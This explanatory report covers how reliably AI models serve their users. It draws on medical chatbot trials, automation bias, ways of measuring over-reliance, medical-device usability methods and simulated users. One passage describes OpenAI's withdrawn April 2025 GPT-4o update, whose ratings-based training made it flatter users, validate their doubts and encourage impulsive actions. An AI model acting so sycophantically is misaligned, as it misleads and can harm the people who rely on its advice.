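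An obvious objection to testing ten groups separately is the amount of work. With no failures allowed, it takes 1,190 conversations instead of 119, and the company would have to repeat the tests after every important change. Running more tests also makes it more likely that some group will pass despite failing too often. If the assistant failed in exactly 2.5% of conversations in all ten groups, there would be a 40% chance that at least one group would pass. Zhao proposes combining light monitoring with occasional full test campaigns, which reduces the work but leaves a period after each small update when nobody knows whether the old figure still holds.

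Privacy limits the method. To build a profile for customers with annual contracts who write in Spanish, the company has to keep and analyse their conversations, and individuals are easier to recognise in smaller groups. The company can ask volunteers instead, but they may have different problems from other customers.

Small groups also produce little data. Forty real conversations in a year, all without a failure, give an upper bound of 7.2% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to 2.5% would take about three years without a failure, and few services stay unchanged for that long. The company can write extra test conversations, but then it has to guess what the group would ask.

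Statistical models can improve estimates for a small group by borrowing information from similar groups. HIP-LLM does this for related types of task, and it lets an assessor add earlier knowledge as a range instead of a single figure. In one example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor believes that a model's success rate at reasoning is between 80% and 90%, and gives that belief as much weight as 30 to 100 observations. The method then returns a range of estimates that reflects how imprecise the belief is. Borrowing is most useful for small groups, but also riskiest for them, because if a group really is different, borrowing pulls its estimate towards the others' and can hide the difference. HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it does not suit assistants that remember earlier conversations.

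These objections are strongest against estimating reliability for every conceivable group, and weaker against separate estimates for a few large groups that the company has reason to think differ, such as monthly and annual customers. When the data cannot support even those estimates, Zhao accepts that the right result may be a cautious bound or a statement that the evidence does not support the claim.

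Engineers have used the basic calculations for decades, but Zhao says nobody has validated his full method, which combines operational profiles, imperfect judges, variation in wording and dependence between conversations in one estimate. He limits the method to language-model services and excludes agents, because an agent's earlier actions change the conditions for its later ones. He also excludes attackers, whose messages need not follow any operational profile. To validate the method, researchers would need to predict a service's failure rate for a group of users, count the failures over the following months, and check whether the predicted intervals contain the true rates as often as they should.

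## Why can a robust system fail the people who use it?

A system can pass every technical and operational test and still leave users with the wrong result, because in those tests the testers supply the questions and mark the answers. In actual use, users have to decide what to ask, understand the reply and choose whether to act on it. They can leave out a fact the answer depends on, misread or reject a correct answer, or accept a wrong one because it sounds convincing.

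Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare people's decisions with those of doctors.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about a health problem. The study recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one model through a plain chat window: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

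Each participant received up to two of ten written cases and imagined being the patient. The cases included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had revised the cases until they agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Each group gave 600 responses.

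They also gave the full cases directly to the models and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

| Model | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition named by the model in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. In each of the three groups that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that no more than about 48% of its responses named one.

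The results for conditions are better evidence about user robustness than the results for actions. Given the whole case, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, so much of the failure on actions came from the models themselves. But they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so a lack of medical knowledge can explain little of the failure on conditions.

The losses happened in two stages. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they worked alone. Participants' final answers named one less often than the conversations did, by at least another 34 points.

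The participants were not ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each, so they had little at stake. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or might be too frightened to. The cases also covered common conditions, and people may behave differently with rare ones.

### Leaving out decisive information

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in 7 of those 16, sometimes because the model asked, but never did in the other 9. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 35% to 70%.

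These participants had the facts in writing, which real patients do not. A patient has to notice a symptom, remember it and realise that it matters. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) points out that people who want to know the cause of their symptoms may not know what to share. Some of the Oxford participants also narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A model can answer that question correctly without mentioning more dangerous causes.

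Users can't always repair a conversation by adding a fact later. In two of the 30 conversations, the model's first suggestions were correct, but it added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it replied only about a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". A test that puts one complete question to the model would miss these errors.

Whether an assistant should guess a missing fact or ask for it depends on how much a wrong guess would harm the user, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. If 90% of the telephone company's customers have monthly plans, an assistant that always assumes a monthly plan will be right for 90% of the people who don't mention their contract. Asking would add a question for all of them to help the one in ten who has a different contract.

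### Misreading a correct answer

In the Oxford trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

When a model lists possible conditions, the user has to finish the diagnosis, despite having the least medical knowledge. A doctor who mentions three possibilities will normally explain which is most likely and which is most urgent. Participants who could not tell which suggestion was important benefited little from the models' knowledge.

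The counts don't show why a correct suggestion disappeared. A participant may have overlooked it, misunderstood it or disbelieved it. These problems have different remedies. For example, a clearer layout might help someone who overlooked the suggestion but not someone who didn't believe it.

More complete answers can also be harder to read. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. This evidence is weak because there were only ten lay raters, whose average age was about 25, and ratings of ease don't measure what people understood. But the telephone company's customer had the same difficulty with the words "on monthly plans".

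### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's advice more weight than its accuracy justifies. It leads people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not point it out.

Generated text makes this easier because a model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. When the Oxford researchers asked participants to explain their choices, two seemed to have judged the model as they would a person, and one said it "seemed pretty confident". The pattern is older than these models, since people also overlooked plausible errors in the study by Zhou and others (2024).

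A more accurate model can lead its users to act on more wrong answers, because checking may not be worth the effort when errors are rare. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of wrong answers, and each wrong answer that gets through wastes an hour of the user's time. If 10% of answers are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 60, or 4.8 minutes, so the user checks everything, and 2% of the answers she acts on are wrong. If a better model gets only 3% of answers wrong, a check saves 1.4 minutes, which is less than the two minutes it takes. She therefore stops checking, and 3% of the answers she acts on are wrong.

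She is acting sensibly, since her average loss, including the time spent on checks, has fallen from 3.2 minutes per answer to 1.8. The problem arises when the errors harm somebody else, as when a doctor saves time but a patient gets the wrong treatment. A user who seldom sees a wrong answer also has few chances to learn to recognize one.

Showing sources might make a model's answers easier to check. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) argues that users have to verify answers themselves because training does not preserve access to the sources. Systems that retrieve documents can cite them, but users then have to judge whether the documents support the answer.

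In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors make that judgement. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer.

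The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 such decisions where they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported CORA.

Relying on citations was sensible on average. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Because this habit usually works, it is hard to suspend when a source is misleading, especially if that source looks like all the others.

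The study has no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from giving physicians a second look at the question. The researchers also didn't assign citations at random. A physician already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have been more likely to see support for it. The result for misleading citations comes from 23 decisions, and the 95% interval for the share of physicians who kept their right answer is 17% to 53%. A randomised trial that gave some physicians wrong answers with convincing citations, and others the same answers without them, would show how much the citations themselves contribute.

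### Rejecting a right answer

Warning users to distrust the system would not have solved the problem for CORA. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 61 of these the physician did not adopt CORA's answer. Physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in only 17 decisions. They rejected good advice and accepted bad advice at similar rates, about 36% and 35%, but they received far more good advice. When they saw no supporting citation, they rejected 33 of 50 right answers.

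Randomised trials also show clinicians doing worse than the model that advises them. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians could list three possible diagnoses for each complex kidney case. Those with help from a model included the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time, against 37.2% for those without it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so clinicians with help gained only about half of the model's advantage over unassisted clinicians. They rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's suggestion.

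The clinicians saw fixed suggestions instead of conversing freely with the model, so they could not have lost much by asking poor questions. The remaining gap of almost 20 points probably comes mostly from how they judged the suggestions. The report of the nephrology trial compares it with two earlier trials. Everett and others found that doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with a model, depending on how they worked with it, while the model alone scored 90%. Goh and others found no clear benefit from access to a model, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups of doctors.

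People sometimes have good reasons to distrust correct advice. The model told one Oxford participant to call a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. A British user who noticed this would be right to doubt the rest of its advice, including any that was correct. Another participant deliberately withheld some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. This is a reasonable way to check an adviser, but it also gives the adviser less information.

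Bean and colleagues suggest that inconsistent answers make it hard for people to form an accurate idea of what a model can do. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar messages. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care. By the definitions used here, this inconsistency is a technical failure, but it can also damage user robustness later if someone learns from it to ignore a warning.

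### Why users' ratings can miss harm

Companies often ask users which answers they like, and this can make a harmful model look successful. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 describes such a case. The update generally did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

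OpenAI concluded that adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. If people tend to approve of agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable. Testing the model by their ratings has the same bias, so it rewards that agreeableness and can't reveal the bias.

A later experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) supports part of this explanation. Participants made decisions about donating money after talking to a language model, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. They also rated more sycophantic advisers, human or AI, as less manipulative. Yet the final donations did not differ between the three groups.

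The experiment could not have found much difference between human and artificial advice, because both kinds of adviser recommended about £36 on average. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, which makes the comparison of ratings harder to interpret. The experiment does show that higher trust need not mean more influence on decisions, so a company that wants to know how its assistant affects people's choices has to measure those choices directly.

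Ratings are also a poor guide to quality when users lack the knowledge to judge it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible*, physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, but laypeople rated all the models favourably, with little difference between them.

### Will better models remove the problem?

The Oxford trial's models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. But a member of the trial team argues that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain (*Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi).

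Tests of newer systems still find serious errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined 960 responses from the consumer health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using variations of 60 cases. In 52% of the emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on respiratory questions. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency. An earlier comparison of 16 ChatGPT models, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, found no overall improvement with newer versions.

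Part of the measured failure comes from the tests. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly replicated the ChatGPT Health study with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models' average triage accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style instructions and 70.1% with messages like a patient's. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences between the health answers people get from consumer chatbots and those researchers get through an API. The Oxford team also used APIs, so its results may not match what people would have got from the ChatGPT app, even in 2024.

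None of these newer tests had members of the public ask the questions and act on the answers, so they can show whether the newer models give better advice, but they don't repeat the Oxford trial. A larger trial did include such users. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. According to a second copy of the entry, participants used either the Chinese language model DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial's results would show whether the Oxford finding extends to another country and model, although that model would also be more than a year old.

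The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of how much a better model could achieve. The models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had all the facts, so perfect medical knowledge would have added only 5 points. A model that was better at drawing out the facts could have gained more. Participants included about half of the models' correct suggestions in their final answers. At that rate, if the model had named a relevant condition in every conversation instead of 69%, participants would have named one about 50% of the time, roughly as often as the control group did without a model.

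For people using a model to do much better than the control group, the model would also have to help them choose between its suggestions. This may well be possible, and newer models may already do it better, but a higher score on medical questions would not show that they do. On some of the Oxford cases, models scored more than 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions, while the people using them scored below 20%.

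### Designs that have helped

Kopka, Wang and colleagues, in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, compared a language model with a high-performing symptom-assessment app. The share of laypeople who made the right decision about seeking care rose from 53.2% to 64.5% after they used the app. With the language model it hardly changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

Symptom-assessment apps typically ask set questions, so users don't have to guess which facts matter. This may explain the gain, but the app's advice may also have been more accurate than the model's. Kopka and colleagues found that people used the technology to gather and analyse information but still combined it and made the final decision themselves. Even an app that asked every necessary question could therefore lose some of its benefit when users make that decision.

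A language model can ask questions too. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a study offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. The study compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that led people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health than the chatbot's, and about as safe. People who used the agents were more likely to report that they felt prepared and knew what to ask.

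This is good evidence that structure can improve a conversation, because participants were randomly assigned to a version. It is weaker evidence about results, because they answered the survey immediately after the conversation, before they could know whether the preparation had helped them with a doctor. Favourable ratings of how prepared people feel can also mislead.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* found that laypeople valued a model that sought context first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. The evidence is qualitative, and people may be more patient about health than about other subjects, where extra questions could annoy those who want a quick answer.

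The nephrology trial also found a clear benefit where Goh and others had found none. Its report gives several possible reasons: the cases were harder, the control group had no other resources to consult, and clinicians may have thought more carefully about the suggestions because they were fixed. Because the trials differed in so many ways, nobody can credit the improvement to the newer model alone.

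### Is this just ordinary human error?

One objection is that it is unfair to blame a language model for its users' habits, since people also leave facts out when they talk to doctors, misread leaflets and ignore good advice from friends. The Oxford trial gives this objection some support, because much of the failure would have happened without any language model. In every group, fewer than half of the responses gave the right course of action, and the control group underestimated the urgency of its cases too.

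The researchers assigned people at random, so the groups were alike before the trial began, and human weakness alone could not explain why the groups with models named fewer relevant conditions than the control group. Something about using the models instead of familiar sources made people worse at that part of the task, but the trial doesn't show what. A health website lists a condition's typical symptoms next to its name, which may help people recognise their own case more than a short chat reply would.

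Doctors interview patients because they expect them to leave things out. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) applies the same standard to chatbots, arguing that they need to get much better at asking for information that patients may not know is relevant. A designer who knows that people will leave out a certain fact can plan for the omission, whoever is to blame for it.

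Users cause some failures themselves. If a customer lies about her contract, or a patient understands that he needs a hospital but decides to stay at home with his children, a clearer reply may not change the outcome. An investigator who records only what users did would count the patient's decision as a failure of the assistant, and would count it as a success if a customer misunderstood her refund deadline but paid on time anyway.

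## How is user robustness tested?

To test user robustness, researchers give people a task with a known correct answer, let them use the system in their own way, and record what they understood and decided. They compare these results with those of similar people working without the system, and with the system's answers when it receives the whole task at once.

### Setting up a human study

The researcher starts by defining the task and the right outcome. To test the billing assistant, the telephone company could give each participant a bill, a contract and a date, and ask what they would do about the late fee. Participants are right only if they choose the right action and can name the deadline, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The contract type should appear among the other contract details, because participants given a complete question could paste it into the chat and would leave nothing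 out.

Participants should resemble the people who will use the system. The company's staff would be a poor choice because they already know that refunds depend on the contract. The company needs customers of different ages and first languages, including some who have never used a chatbot and some who dictate their messages.

The researcher then randomly assigns participants to work with the assistant or without it. Those without it should have whatever they would otherwise use, such as the company's website, or the study will exaggerate the benefit. Separately, the researcher gives the complete task directly to the assistant. The three results allow three comparisons:

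- Human with system against human alone shows whether the system helps.
- Human with system against system alone shows how much good advice gets lost when people ask, read and decide, or how many of the system's mistakes they catch.
- System alone against human alone shows how much people could gain by passing on every fact and following every answer.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made all three comparisons with 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered some questions alone and others with one of two models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When the models worked alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher on average. When people used them, its lead was only 9 points, or 5 if the people had first tried each question themselves. A company choosing between a cheap model and an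 expensive one could easily overpay if it looked only at how the models score alone.

In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama did no worse than Llama alone. They asked incomplete questions, but Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o, and they made up for the incomplete questions by catching some of those mistakes. The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong although GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly 50 times out of 50. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, so most of these failures did not come from people rejecting a correct answer.

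The score for the system alone depends on how the researcher asks the questions. When Chang and colleagues made the models reply with a single letter, the scores differed from those of people using the models by an average of 21 points, compared with 10 points when the models could reply freely.

The researcher should also report results for each group of users. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people played customers of an online shop served by a GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The 33.4% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 22 people, but an overall average of 45.2% alone would have hidden the difference. Xian and colleagues call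 this gap between the best-served and worst-served groups "group robustness".

### Why satisfaction is not success

Since users' ratings can miss harm, the researcher can record satisfaction but needs a separate check of the outcome.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, show that users' judgments of an agent can differ greatly from its benchmark scores. They had 451 people play customers in the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, which scores an agent by the final state of a database. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes.

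Either verdict can be wrong. The database check can fail an agent that solved the problem in an unexpected way, and a customer can't see that the agent has changed the wrong booking. When the two disagree this much, researchers should have someone read a sample of the conversations before trusting either measure.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance and under-reliance are conditional probabilities, because each applies to only one kind of advice:

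over-reliance = P(user accepts the advice | the advice is wrong)

under-reliance = P(user rejects the advice | the advice is right)

An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether users reject the wrong advice or the right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which a system offers three pieces of advice, two of them right, and a user follows two. If she rejects the wrong one and finds the right answer herself, she gets all three right. If she rejects one of the right ones, she gets only one right. Her acceptance rate is 67% in both cases.

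A stricter measure counts only cases in which the person and the system disagree. If a customer already thought she had 14 days and the assistant tells her the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the system's answer when it differs from their own. The rates of about 35% for the dermatologists who used CORA use this stricter measure.

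This measure requires researchers to ask for an answer before showing the advice, which can change how people use the system. People who have already answered may ask narrower questions or defend their first answer. Chang and colleagues therefore had some participants answer first and let others go straight to the chatbot. After people used the chatbot, 54% of wrong first answers became right and 10% of right first answers became wrong. These figures measure the benefit of the whole conversation, not rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, because they include conversations in which the model gave no clear advice.

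Over-reliance is hard to measure with a good system because the system rarely gives wrong advice. If people follow wrong advice 60% of the time, a researcher needs about 100 decisions on wrong advice to estimate that rate with a standard error of 5 points. With a system that is right 90% of the time, that takes about 1,000 decisions in total. Making a third of the advice wrong reduces the total to about 300. The researcher can do this by writing the wrong advice or by choosing questions that the system is known to get wrong. But people who keep seeing errors may become suspicious, and the study would then understate over-reliance in normal use. Researchers also need to give participants the right answers afterwards, especially about health or money.

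Tests of user robustness should include some wrong advice that appears to have independent support. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from two AI systems. When teams had been right at first, wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of cases, but in more than 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

### Which repair helps most?

Suppose a system's advice is right 90% of the time. Users accept 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. When they reject advice, they work out their own answer and are right half the time. Their own answer may match the advice they rejected, so users who reject right advice may still be right.

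Let a be the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice that users accept, w the share of wrong advice they accept, and h the share of their own answers that are right. Their final accuracy is

a[r + (1 − r)h] + (1 − a)(1 − w)h.

With the numbers above, this is 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 78.5%. People who ignored the system would score 50%, and the system alone scores 90%. Under-reliance is 30% and over-reliance is 60%.

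The table changes one rate at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| What improves | Accuracy after a 10-point improvement | Accuracy after a complete repair |
|---|---|---|
| More of the advice is right (90% to 100%) | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Users accept more of the right advice (70% to 80%, or to 100%) | 83.0% | 92.0% |
| Users' own answers are better (50% to 60%, or to 100%) | 81.6% | 94.0% |
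| Users accept less of the wrong advice (60% to 50%, or to 0%) | 79.0% | 81.5% |

Raising the accuracy of the advice by 10 points gives the largest gain of the 10-point changes, but the developers would have to remove every remaining error to achieve it. Getting users to accept more of the right advice helps nine times as much as getting them to accept less of the wrong advice, because they receive nine times as much right advice. If the system were right only half the time, these two changes in behaviour would help equally.

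This is why a general warning can reduce accuracy. Suppose a notice saying "this assistant makes mistakes" lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% and acceptance of right advice from 70% to 65%. Over-reliance falls by 20 points and under-reliance rises by only 5, yet final accuracy falls from 78.5% to about 77.3%.

Accepting all the advice in this example would raise accuracy to 90%, but it would also raise the share of decisions in which someone acts on wrong advice from 6% to 10%. If acting on wrong advice does more than about four times as much harm as a mistake people make on their own, accepting everything is worse overall. For example, a patient who wrongly ignores a chatbot and phones a doctor loses some time, while one who wrongly trusts it may stay at home with a serious illness.

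### What medical devices can teach

Medical device makers already use a method called usability engineering, or human factors engineering, to find users' mistakes. Newman (2019), a usability engineer, dates the international standard, IEC 62366, to 2007, with a revision in 2015, and explains that makers must treat a use error as a defect, just like a broken component. In the United States, the main guidance is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) from the FDA, which regulates medical devices. The FDA (August 2026) has since issued a new edition with the same stated purpose. The definitions below come from the 2016 edition, which recommends these methods but doesn't legally require them.

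A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. A use error is an action or omission that the maker did not expect and that produces a result the user did not expect. The result must also be one that did or could lead to harm, and that was not caused by device failure alone. An action or omission can be a use error whether or not the user was careless. Deliberately reckless use is instead classed as abnormal use if no reasonable design could have prevented it.

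Medical device makers list the tasks users will perform and the errors they might make. They then run formative evaluations, in which they watch people use early versions to find weaknesses while designers can still correct them. Once the design is finished, they run a validation test to look for errors that could cause serious harm. The FDA puts severity ahead of probability in deciding what to fix, because the probability of a use error is hard to determine and makers discover many errors only when they watch somebody use the device.

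*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) includes the table that makers use to record this analysis. A shortened version for the pharmacy chatbot that Xian and colleagues sketch might contain these rows.

| Critical task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Change to the design | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the chatbot about other medicines | The customer leaves out a blood thinner | Internal bleeding | The chatbot asks for a full list before it recommends a painkiller | The participant's case notes include a blood thinner among other details |
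| Understand the dose limit | The customer takes the daily limit as a single dose | Overdose | The reply states the single dose and the daily limit on separate lines | The participant says how many tablets to take, and when |
| Act on advice to see a doctor | The customer buys a medicine instead | Delayed treatment | The chatbot stops offering products and explains the danger | The participant chooses what to do next |

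Much of this also applies to open-ended chat. The telephone company can decide which misunderstandings would harm customers most, watch people use an early version, and correct the design. Asking people directly what they understood is particularly useful because it helps distinguish misreading from disbelief, which the counts in the Oxford trial could not do. A participant who can repeat the advice but chooses something else probably didn't misread it.

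The method assumes a limited set of tasks, which makes it harder to apply to chatbots. An infusion pump has a certain number of buttons and settings, so its maker can list what users are supposed to do. People can ask a chatbot about anything, and the developer may have no particular action in mind to compare with what users do. A validation test gives little assurance about tasks it doesn't include. Like debug testing, it also looks for errors rather than estimating how often they occur.

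Updates are another difficulty. Fiala and Maiorana describe software that detects lesions in the gut. Its maker improves the detection algorithm but leaves the screen, labels, training and intended users unchanged, so the application for approval needs no new test data from users. A chatbot developer could not safely reason the same way, because the FDA defines the user interface as everything the user sees, hears or touches, and a new language model changes the wording of almost every reply. People may interpret the new replies differently, even if the medical answers are better.

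### Can language models stand in for users?

Studies with people take time, so many developers have another language model play the user. In τ-bench, for example, the simulated customer receives instructions, such as which order to return, and talks to the agent until the task is finished. Evidence from 2026 suggests these simulations are useful for finding faults but don't reliably predict how often real people will succeed.

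Seshadri and colleagues tested this on 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. To choose the tasks, they ran every shop task five times with simulated customers and picked three at each level of success, from zero successes to five. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each, with about 40 people in most groups.

Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%, close to its 45.2% with Americans. But the rates differed more at some difficulty levels. The agent never completed the hardest tasks with simulated customers but completed 30.8% of them with people. On tasks it completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Across all levels, the gap averaged 15.1 percentage points, regardless of which rate was higher.

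Some of this gap is probably due to chance. The researchers used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to compare with people. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time, so another five runs would probably have produced some successes on the "hardest" tasks. Such chance effects can't explain the differences between groups, since all the groups did tasks from the same set. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

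The result also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more polite and gave more details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. An agent that rarely receives incomplete requests has few chances to fail by not asking for missing details.

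People playing customers are also an imperfect standard. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some participants may have skipped part of their instructions because they didn't need the goods, whereas a real customer is less likely to forget why she contacted the shop.

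Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. A language model read part of a conversation and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated each real and simulated message from 0 to 4 for how close the customer seemed to buying. The simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points higher for those who did not. Among customers who did not pay, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones.

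Telling the simulator that it could lose interest cut the average error to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers remained. Chen concludes that better instructions can't solve the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some difference. It has no information about who will eventually buy, so it will overstate the interest of people who later leave and understate the interest of those who later buy. There is stronger evidence that ordinary simulators produce users who are too willing on average. This matters for user robustness because a customer who gives up has not reached the right result.

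Attempts to make simulators more realistic have had mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of mental-health chatbots, instructed its simulated users to leave when they no longer expected anything useful. Many left in apparent frustration, but that alone doesn't show that real people would have left at the same point.

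Training simulators on real conversations is promising. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants score substantially lower with simulators trained this way. But a lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Zhou and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often with four specialised simulators than with people, which they attribute to the simulators' trouble following their instructions. Chang and colleagues tested realism more directly, by predicting people's accuracy on questions that the simulator had not seen. Training raised the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. But Llama's own accuracy on those questions already correlated with people's at 0.61, so the simulator added little there.

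This evidence supports using simulators to look for faults, repeat the same conversations after an update, and discard very poor versions before people try them. If an agent refunds the wrong order for a clear and patient simulated customer, the developer has found a real problem. The evidence doesn't support using simulators alone to estimate success rates, compare groups of users, or measure satisfaction.

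Simulation could plausibly be used to rank similar assistants, but this has not been proven, because both τ-bench studies kept the agent fixed in their main comparisons with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents by simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Developers can also replay real messages with controlled changes. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) did this after its simulated players of the board game Othello failed to reproduce one of the patterns in people's conversations.

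### Limits of human trials

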